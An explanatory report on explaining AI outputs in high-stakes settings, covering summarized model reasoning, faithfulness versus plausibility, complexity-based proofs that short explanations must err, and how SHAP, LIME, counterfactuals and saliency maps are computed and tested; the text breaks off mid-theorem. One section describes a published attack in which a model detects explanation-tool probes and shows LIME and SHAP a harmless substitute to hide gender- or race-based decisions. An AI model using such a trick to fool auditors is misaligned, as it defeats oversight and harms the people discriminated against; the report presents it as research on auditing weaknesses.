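# Explaining AI outputs in high-stakes settings: why explanations are approximate and what they can usefully provide

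## What AI systems offer as explanations, and what a complete one would contain

An explanation of an AI output is an account, meant for a person, of why the system produced it. AI systems now advise doctors, lenders and courts, but nobody, including the companies that build them, can fully state how the most capable ones reach a given answer. Users instead get substitutes for a full explanation, and explainable AI is the research field that develops them. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the field became an organised effort in 2016. That year, the US defence research agency DARPA began funding it, and the European Union adopted a data protection law widely associated with a "right to explanation".

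Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can safely take the antifungal drug fluconazole. The system answers that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the doctor may need to lower the warfarin dose. It also gives two citations, a "high confidence" label and a paragraph explaining that fluconazole slows the liver enzyme that clears warfarin, so warfarin builds up in the blood.

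Clinicians routinely put questions to AI systems. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, reports that about 950,000 US clinicians sent 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI platform, in two and a half years, and that monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. Many of the questions were outside the clinician's own specialty, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

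### Where the parts of the answer come from

The answer comes from a language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The other parts come from more varied sources.

To produce citations, software usually searches a database of articles for the question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with reference marks. In some systems, a separate step instead matches sources to the finished answer. A citation therefore shows that an article was available or resembles the answer, but the article may not have influenced the answer, because the model also draws on its training. The editorial that accompanied the study of OpenEvidence's users, as relayed by the medical site iamedicale in *OpenEvidence* (2026), warned that a reference does not guarantee a correct reading of the article or its relevance to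 the patient.

A confidence indicator such as "high confidence" is ambiguous. The model may have written the phrase the same way it wrote the rest of its answer, or software may have calculated it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. The label may also grade the literature. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that rates the certainty of the cited studies by adapting GRADE, the method behind World Health Organization guidelines. A high grade there means that the evidence is strong, and it would stay high even if the model had misread that evidence.

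This report uses "stated reasons" to mean the account a language model writes of how it reached its answer. The model often writes this account as part of its reply, by the same process that produced the answer. Many recent models also generate a long working text before they reply, in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. Some products display a version of this text, but users rarely see the original. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the visible text is a summary written by a different model and that no setting returns the raw version. Many Claude models show none of this text by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar practice for o3 and o4-mini, which expose their reasoning only in summarized form.

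None of these explanations records the computation behind the output. The paragraph about the liver enzyme may correctly explain how the drugs interact, and the doctor can check it in a textbook, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its warning. The model could have written the same paragraph whether it represented the enzyme and worked forward from it or drew on thousands of training documents in which the two drug names appeared next to the word "bleeding".

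A loan applicant is likely to get another kind of explanation, the factor summary. It lists the inputs said to have mattered most, such as high debt and a short credit history, often with weights. Common tools produce these lists by approximating the AI model with a separate explanation model (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*).

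### Having every number

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. Researchers call these intermediate values activations. Layers also mix information between tokens, so the list for "fluconazole" comes to depend on the "warfarin" earlier in the sentence. Finally, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

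Training sets a model's parameters by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them slightly to improve the predictions. Developers design this process but do not write the parameters by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, reports that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

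The number of operations alone makes it impossible for a person to follow a large model's computation step by step. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a 300-token answer takes about 60 trillion. A person doing one per second would need nearly two million years to finish.

Scale is only part of the difficulty. A model's developer can read every parameter, repeat any run exactly and change any number to see what happens, which no biologist can do with a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the complete trace of the calculation is therefore always available as a full explanation of a sort. The trace even amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it doesn't provide understanding. A doctor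 who absorbed it would still not know whether the model would have given the same warning for a different antifungal. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, understanding requires an account short enough to grasp and general enough to predict new cases.

Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than adding and wrapping around as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though they could see every parameter.

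### What a complete account would need

Mechanistic understanding means knowing the internal steps by which a model turns an input into an output. For the warfarin answer, a complete account would have to identify the representations involved, which are patterns of activations that stand for things like "blood thinner" or "slows the enzyme". Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria require more than a pattern that correlates with the enzyme. The model must also use the pattern, so that removing it damages performance, and it must be possible to make the pattern misfire. For example, inserting the "slows the enzyme" pattern when the model processes a question about a harmless drug should push the model towards a false warning.

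The account would then have to describe the computations that combine these representations, including every causal step from the doctor's question to the words on the screen. It would have to match the model at each step, because an explanation that reproduces only the final outputs might describe a different method that gives the same results.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a test for whether an explanation is complete. The test keeps the internal variables that the explanation names, replaces all the others with values drawn from a baseline, and checks whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the explanation is approximately complete for that behaviour and that choice of replacements. The result can still mislead, since several internal mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. For example, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde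 and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams whose apparently valid explanations of the same model contradicted each other.

Even a complete account of the network would not explain everything on the doctor's screen. The network produces probabilities, while the software around it runs the search, chooses each token and summarizes the reasons. A complete explanation would have to cover that software too. No developer can provide such an explanation for a paragraph of medical advice from a large model.

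### Opaque models, interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An opaque model here means one whose computation is too large or tangled for a person to follow, even with full access to it. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own formula or rules serve as the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete example, a three-rule model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant can read this, see which rule applied and dispute the facts behind it.

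Secrecy is a separate problem. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used for the same kind of prediction, takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin suspects from the tool's documentation that the formula would be interpretable if the owner published it. Publishing a large language model's parameters would not make the model interpretable.

Explanations of opaque models are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate step generates them after the model has produced its output. Rudin argues that such explanations must be imperfect, because if a simpler explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation can also match many of a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produced them. For example, if a model uses only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in US data, a post hoc rule based on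 race could reproduce many of its predictions even though the model never used race.

### Faithful and plausible

That rule would fail to be faithful. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction in the form that much later work adopted, and they give the case of a judge who sees a risk prediction with an explanation attached and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, they argue, because the judge will act on it and has no reason to look further. (Some writers also call a text "faithful" when it sticks to the user's input or to a source document, a different property, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language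 Models* (2025) cautions.)

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is especially important for language models, because their training rewards fluent and convincing text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their self-explanations as plausible by default, with no comparable pressure to be faithful.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model just by reading it closely, because they would already need to understand the model. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, such as deleting the input words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

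An explanation can help someone make a decision even if it is not faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would be false every time. Faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since any explanation is an approximation and loses information. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" for a given use.

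### Who is asking

The use of an explanation depends on who receives it. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes between staff whose decisions an AI system supports, people affected by those decisions, and auditors or outside reviewers.

A doctor has expertise but very little time, and needs to know whether the system's answer is right for this patient. The patient has less knowledge to judge the answer with and different interests, as does a refused loan applicant, who will want to know in plain language the grounds for the decision, which personal data went into it and whom to ask for a human review. An auditor cares less about any single output than about how often the system errs across thousands of them, for which groups, what data it was trained on and whether the operator kept records. A paragraph about liver enzymes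 could serve the doctor fairly well and be nearly useless to the auditor.

The ICO lists six types of explanation, and only one, the "rationale", concerns the reasons that led to the outcome. The others cover responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. An organisation can supply much of the information for these five without knowing how its model works internally.

Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost in providing explanations, including lost accuracy when designers choose a simpler model, stored decision logs that can conflict with privacy rules, and details that help people game the system. They argue that explanations are worth giving only when the benefits exceed these costs, which will often be true for a car crash but seldom for a music recommendation. Reasonable effort here means giving the most useful account of an output that someone can at proportionate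 cost when a complete one is out of reach. The remaining questions are what that account should include, and whether the explanations now on offer help people judge an output or mostly reassure them.

People who work on explaining AI outputs disagree about what to prioritize. Rudin would use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, which would remove the need for post hoc explanations. Afroogh and colleagues would put validation first, with qualified experts testing outputs against established knowledge and real results. The ICO's guidance reflects the view that people are owed the reasons for decisions about them, because they can't challenge a decision coherently without those reasons. Others accept partial explanations of opaque models if the explanations help a person check the output.

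## Mathematical proofs that a short explanation must leave something out

Suppose a simple medical system answers "warn" or "don't warn" based on ten yes/no facts about a patient, such as whether the patient takes warfarin. Ten facts can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A rule for the system assigns one of the two answers to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

Suppose an explanation of the rule can be at most 800 bits long, or about 100 characters of text. Fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ texts are that short. Even if each described a different rule exactly, they would cover fewer than one rule in 10⁶⁷. Almost every rule therefore has no exact description that short, in English or in any other notation chosen in advance.

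Inexact descriptions can do much better. An 800-bit description could record the answers for the first 800 combinations in a fixed order. A reader who assumes "warn" for the other 224 will get about half of those right, so on a typical rule about 89% of the answers will be correct.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Real models are not rules picked at random, and some rules are much shorter than their full tables. "Warn if the patient takes both warfarin and fluconazole" fits on one line, although its table has 1,024 entries. Mathematicians measure how regular a rule is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length attached. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a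 program for a rule shows that the rule's complexity is at most that program's length, but a shorter program might exist.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured how strongly neural networks favour simple rules. They used small networks with seven yes/no inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸ rules, set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rules the networks computed. In place of Kolmogorov complexity, they used a measure based on how far a compression method can shrink a rule's table of outputs. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones. Even for a network set up to weaken this preference, they estimated that the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule.

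The preference also helped the networks learn. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. When the true rule was simple, networks with the stronger preference made fewer errors, while a learner with no preference did no better than chance. This suggests that if a network works on new cases, it has found regularities, so its behaviour can be described in less space than a full table. For a large model, that description could still be far too long for anyone to read.

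### An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function, g, that takes the same inputs as the model, f, and predicts its outputs. An explanation counts as readable if its Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), is at most some limit k. The explanation error is then the smallest error that any readable explanation can achieve:

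ε(k) = the minimum of error(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k

The error can be either the average disagreement over the inputs the model is likely to receive or the largest disagreement on any input. Raising k never increases the error, which reaches zero when k equals the model's own complexity, K(f).

By Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model for at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, the two would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model. That is impossible, because K(f) is defined as the length of the shortest program that computes the model.

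This formalizes Rudin's argument that a simpler explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. It applies to any explanation precise enough to predict outputs, including rule lists and decision trees.

The theorem depends on the complexity of the model's behaviour, which can be much lower than the size of its parameter file suggests. For example, "add the numbers and wrap around" predicts every output of the small network that learned clock arithmetic. By Rao's definition, this explanation has no error, even though it misdescribes the network's method.

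The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input. For example, a model might read 1,000 yes/no facts and follow a one-line rule with a single arbitrary exception. Specifying which of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations is the exception usually takes about 1,000 bits, so the one-line rule is much simpler than the model. Yet the rule is wrong about only that combination, which may never describe a real patient.

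Rao uses the theorem to argue that no regulation can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also ensure that explanations are readable and have negligible error. Without restrictions on capability, a model can become more complex than any explanation people can read, and every readable explanation of it will then be wrong about some input. Regulators would have to limit model complexity, accept some error, or give up on readable explanations.

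This argument relies on the worst-case measure of error. The one-line rule above fails by that measure, although its average error is almost zero. A regulator who measured average error could have a readable and almost perfectly accurate explanation of that model. If a model outputs a score on a continuous scale, even the worst-case error could be tiny, because the proof requires only that the two scores differ, perhaps by a millionth of a point. Rao has therefore shown that regulators cannot demand zero error for every model, but has not shown that they must accept errors large enough to matter.

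Rao also makes the more practical proposal that a requirement to explain a model should specify the purpose of the explanation, the inputs it has to cover and how much error it may contain. A demand for "full explainability" specifies none of these. The proposal does not depend on the three-way impossibility.

### Explaining one case instead of the whole model

A global explanation covers every input to a model, while a local explanation covers one input and those close to it. In the example with ten facts, each patient has ten neighbours who differ from them in a single fact. Recording the answers for the patient and all ten neighbours takes only 11 bits, even if the full rule has no pattern. A doctor could learn from these answers that the warning would disappear if the patient stopped taking warfarin, and that no other single change would remove it. That explanation is short, exact and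 useful, but it does not cover patients who differ in two or more facts, and a doctor who applied it to them could be wrong.

For a given limit on complexity, the best local explanation always has a worst-case error at least as low as the best global one, because a global explanation can also serve as a local one. Rao argues that local explanations can also be much simpler when a model's output changes gradually with its inputs. One way to describe such a model globally is to divide the range of each input into intervals and record one output for each cell. With ten intervals per input, two inputs give 100 cells and ten inputs give 10 billion. The length of this description grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though many models have shorter descriptions. The exponent can also be smaller for real data. If a model's 1,000 inputs vary together in only about ten independent ways, the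 exponent is about ten rather than 1,000.

One recorded output may be enough to describe a model's behavior near a single input. Suppose a lender's risk score changes by at most 2 points for every $1,000 of debt, and an error of 4 points is acceptable. If an applicant scores 62, then "about 62" adequately describes the score of every otherwise identical applicant whose debt is within $2,000 of theirs.

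Rao claims that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where L is the model's maximum rate of change, r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the acceptable error. The proof works only if the neighbourhood is small enough for one output to cover it. Larger neighbourhoods must be divided into cells, each with its own output, and the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those outputs.

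The case the proof does cover is of little use to the applicant, because "about 62" doesn't show which factors raised the score. An explanation can show that only if it covers a neighbourhood in which the score changes noticeably. Such neighbourhoods can be very large for language models. If a question has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000, about two million other questions differ from it by one token.

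### Complex tasks and good performance

Rao's results take the model as given, so one response is to build a simpler model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, examine whether a simpler model could still perform well. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI operates in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour. Earlier impossibility proofs covered particular kinds of explanation, such as factor summaries, but theirs applies to explanations of any form.

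They define each condition, or something it requires, mathematically:

- **Complexity** is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y when given the input X. They average it over the inputs and outputs in the environment.
- **Performance** is the log perplexity, −log₂ Q(Y|X), where Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model assigns to the right output. It is zero if the model is certain of the right output and rises by one each time that probability halves.
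- **Interpretability** requires a short explanation, so they measure its length.
- **Complete faithfulness** means that a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output from the explanation, to any desired precision. This concerns what the model outputs rather than how it works inside, although the proof also covers internal values if they count as part of the output.

The result is an inequality, where E means an average over the environment, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the maximum number of bits per character:

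E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[L × |e|] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] − small terms

The expected log perplexity plus the expected length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least the expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity, up to two small terms, a constant and one that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the right output. Since the explanation gives the probability of every output, it allows a code in which an output with probability Q takes about −log₂ Q bits, so likelier outputs get shorter codewords. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces the output, so their combined length must be at least the output's Kolmogorov complexity. For example, if the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, the codeword takes about 3,000 bits and the explanation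 must supply about 7,000, or about 1,000 characters at seven bits each.

Complexity that the model cannot predict does not make the explanation longer. A record of 1,000 coin flips is complex, but a model can do no better than give every sequence the same probability, and one sentence can state that exactly. An explanation has to be long when the model has learned many things that follow no pattern. Suppose a model answers a million unrelated factual questions correctly and with near certainty, and each answer takes 20 bits to specify. If we apply the proof to all million questions at once, a completely faithful explanation of the whole model needs about 20 million bits, or nearly three million characters.

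The inequality also applies to an explanation of the model's output probabilities for a single question, but the explanation can be much shorter. A yes/no answer has almost no complexity, so an explanation of any length satisfies the inequality. A program can produce a longer answer by printing its text, so the required explanation is never much longer than the answer itself, or roughly another paragraph for the paragraph about warfarin.

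A short, completely faithful explanation of a single answer may also be useless. "The model gives 'warn' a probability of 97% and 'don't warn' 3%" meets Suzuki and Wang's definition for one patient, but it gives the doctor no reason for the warning.

Nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they are hypothesizing that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for their result to matter. They point out that computers generated text poorly until large language models arrived, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't measure the complexity.

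### Readable and incomplete explanations

By Suzuki and Wang's definition, a model's code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation. But by their figures, a person reading non-stop would need about seven years to get through a small model's 7 billion parameters, even with each one compressed to four bits.

Some long texts are easy to understand, such as "01" repeated a million times. Suzuki and Wang argue that a proof ruling out short explanations also rules out long, regular ones, because any text this regular has a short equivalent.

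The reverse does not hold, since a short text can be unreadable. The 800 recorded answers in the first example take up only as much space as 100 characters, but a doctor could see no reasoning in them. Readers also bring their own knowledge, so a pharmacist learns much more from "Fluconazole slows the enzyme that clears warfarin" than most patients do. In the proofs, this knowledge is part of the fixed program that interprets the explanation, and it affects the constant in the inequality. For an expert reader, that constant could be large enough to make the limit on short explanations much weaker. Rao's open problems include finding measures of complexity that better match human thinking.

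Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should usually give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem doesn't show how much an incomplete explanation must lose, which they leave to future work, but one of their constructions shows that the loss can be tiny. In it, the environment's exact description is longer than the model's explanation by any chosen amount, yet the model performs almost as well as possible. It misses only a slight shift in probability between two outputs, one of which is very hard to describe.

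What an explanation leaves out may or may not matter to the person using it. A doctor doesn't need to know why the model wrote "raises" rather than "increases", but could make a serious mistake if the explanation omits that the model would have dropped the warning for a patient at a different hospital. The proofs establish that something is left out, but not whether it matters, so researchers have to test explanations on actual models.

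## How factor summaries are calculated, and how they perform in tests

Factor summaries come from repeatable calculations, so researchers can compare them with the models they describe. The comparison is easiest with a model small enough to write out. Suppose a lender gives every applicant a risk score that starts at 10, rises by 40 if the applicant has both low income and high debt, and by 20 for a missed payment. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 45.

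| Factors the applicant has | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only low income, or only high debt | 10 | Approve |
| A missed payment, alone or with one of the other two | 30 | Approve |
| Low income and high debt | 50 | Refuse |
| All three | 70 | Refuse |

One applicant has all three factors and wants to know why the lender said no. Three common methods give three different answers.

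### Shapley values

SHAP, probably the most widely used tool for factor summaries, uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the formula divides 60 points among the three factors. The 60 points are the difference between the applicant's score of 70 and the 10 that someone with none of the factors would score.

The calculation adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when each factor is added. Low income adds 40 points if high debt is already there and nothing if it isn't. High debt comes before low income in three of the six orders, so low income adds 20 on average. High debt also adds 20 on average, for the same reason. The missed payment adds 20 in every order, so all three factors get 20 points.

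The general formula for factor i is a sum over every set S of factors that leaves out i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set S, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For low income, only two sets contribute. High debt alone has a weight of 1/6, and high debt with the missed payment has a weight of 1/3, so the result is 40 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 20.

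*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out four conditions that only Shapley's formula meets. The shares must add up to the total. A factor that never changes the score must get nothing, and two factors with identical effects must get equal shares. If one score is the sum of two others, each factor's share of it must be the sum of that factor's shares of the other two.

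These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but the applicant probably wants to know what to change. Removing just low income or just high debt would lower the score to 30 and reverse the refusal, while removing just the missed payment would leave the score at 50, still a refusal. The missed payment never affects any applicant's decision at this lender, because the cut-off of 45 separates people who have both low income and high debt from everyone else. It gets a third of the credit because the formula was applied to the score rather than the decision. Applied to the decision, the same formula would give half the credit each to low income and high debt, and none to the missed payment.

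Someone also has to decide what it means for a factor to be absent. Software can't simply remove an income of $31,000, so it substitutes the value from a reference, such as an average customer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the choice of reference as often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation. If the lender's reference customer has high debt but neither of the other factors, the applicant's debt gets 0 points and low income gets 40.

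Some versions of SHAP draw the substitute values from all customers, while others draw them only from customers who match the applicant on the factors already present. The two versions agree in general only if the factors are statistically independent. The second version can credit a factor that the model never uses. For example, if everyone with a missed payment rented their home and nobody else did, the second version would split the missed payment's credit equally between the two factors.

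### Local linear fits

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the procedure as a search for the weighted sum g that minimizes

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the real applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many factors.

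The applicant scores 70, and the three copies that each lack one factor score 30, 30 and 50. Ignoring the penalty, one weighted sum matches all four scores exactly. It starts at −30, then adds 40 for low income, 40 for high debt and 20 for a missed payment. These weights correctly show the effect of removing any one factor from this applicant. But for someone with only a missed payment, the sum predicts −10, while the true score is 30. The sum subtracts 40 for each of the two missing factors, whereas the model's score drops by only 40 in total when both are missing.

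If all eight possible combinations get equal weight, the best fit starts at 0 and adds 20 for each factor. It is wrong by 10 points for every applicant. For people with low income and high debt but no missed payment, it predicts 40, which would mean approval, but the lender refuses them. The weight for low income is 40 or 20 depending on how far from the applicant the fit extends, a setting the applicant never sees. SHAP can use the same procedure. Slack and colleagues explain that a common version of SHAP chooses π and Ω on game-theoretic grounds instead of by rule of thumb.

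### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Software searches for the altered record x′ that minimizes the distance d(x, x′) from the real record x, subject to f(x′) ≤ 45. The loan applicant has two equally short explanations. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had not been low, and would also have approved it if their debt had not been high.

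Both statements are exact, and the applicant can act on them. They depend on the choice of d, which has to compare changes as different as a pay rise and a debt repayment. A model with many inputs may have hundreds of counterfactuals, and the lender picks which to show. Each one also holds only if nothing else changes, including the model. The law partly determines whether such a statement gives an applicant enough to contest a refusal.

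### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the model

For an image classifier, the factors are pixels and the summary is usually a heatmap called a saliency map. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel were made slightly brighter. Other kinds produce cleaner pictures. Nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like, so researchers can't check a map's accuracy directly.

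Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a less demanding requirement, that a map reflecting what a network learned should change when that learning is erased. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps after each step. Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that works from a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, barely changed. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, software that outlines shapes without any trained model.

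Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network's layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the method's map, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorize but not generalize from. Some of the resulting maps still looked plausible enough to mislead an analyst.

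Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in the test. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on a black background, even an untrained network has little to respond to except the digit, so its map may match the trained network's because both are reasonable. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Its earlier failure was therefore partly due to the images. They also concluded that the test may be too weak to show which methods are good.

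Researchers still use the randomization test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a standard measure, and recent methods get very different results. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), maps from a new method had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals after full randomization, over 100 images. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the researchers randomized the last three layers. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. For one kind of map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), cosine similarity, a common measure, was still 0.96 after randomization, which looks like a failure. But the areas marked as the most important tenth of the image before and after randomization overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would produce.

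A map that passes these tests may still give little information. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, points out that a highlight on the T-wave, one of the bumps in a heartbeat's trace, could refer to its height, shape or timing. A cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each.

### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both rely on altered copies of real records, and many of these copies are unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues exploited this. They trained a classifier to tell real records from altered ones and used it to switch between two models:

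e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model f discriminates, and ψ is harmless. Real applicants get decisions from f, while the explanation tool mostly sees ψ.

On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, one model decided by gender alone, and a second model, used to disguise it, relied on loan payments as a share of income. The disguise removed gender from the top of LIME's list of factors for 91% of the test applicants and from the top of SHAP's list for 85%. When the disguised model predicted reoffending from race alone, the figures were 100% for LIME and 84% for SHAP. SHAP's figure fell to 67% when the second model used two factors instead of one.

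The version of the attack designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as the discriminatory model in every test case, but the version designed to fool SHAP did so for only 80% of the German applicants. The attacker also has to know which tool the auditor will use, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Other researchers have proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). A simpler precaution is for the auditor to compare approval rates for men and women in the lender's records. The attack does not hide discrimination there, so the auditor would notice a model that decides mostly by gender.

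### Methods that disagree

Honest users also get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

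The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared each method's 11 most important words. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of these words. On a dataset that described defendants by only seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of factors and the complexity of the model.

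The results for images depended on what counted as a factor. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of an image, whereas two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

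Later work has confirmed the disagreement but changed how researchers interpret it. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each method answers a different question. In the loan example, both numbers are right, because 20 is low income's fair share of the 60 points and 40 is how much the score would drop without it. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose that anyone who publishes a factor summary should report the choices behind it, such as the reference. These choices can matter even within one method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines this for systems that detect floods in radar images, where the explanation can change depending on how the software hides parts of the image.

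*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between the methods to correlated or interacting factors, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. This would work for the lender, because among people with high debt the score is 10, plus 40 for low income, plus 20 for a missed payment. SHAP and LIME both give those numbers when applied only within that group.

### Identical summaries of different models

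Suppose a second lender also starts at 10 but adds 20 for each of the three factors, with no special rule for combinations. The applicant scores 70 there too, and SHAP again gives 20 points to each factor. Removing any one factor lowers the second lender's score to 50, and the lender still refuses the loan. Paying off the debt would get the applicant a loan from the first lender but not from the second, even though the two factor summaries are identical.

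Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its points add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference. It is linear, in the sense used here, if it scores each factor's effect on its own whenever the model just adds up a separate effect for each factor. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

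Suppose the applicant wants to know whether the risk score rises or falls with a small increase in debt. Any rule for answering from the factor summary has a sensitivity, the probability of detecting a rise when there is one, and a specificity, the probability of correctly ruling one out. The theorem states that, in the worst case over possible models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

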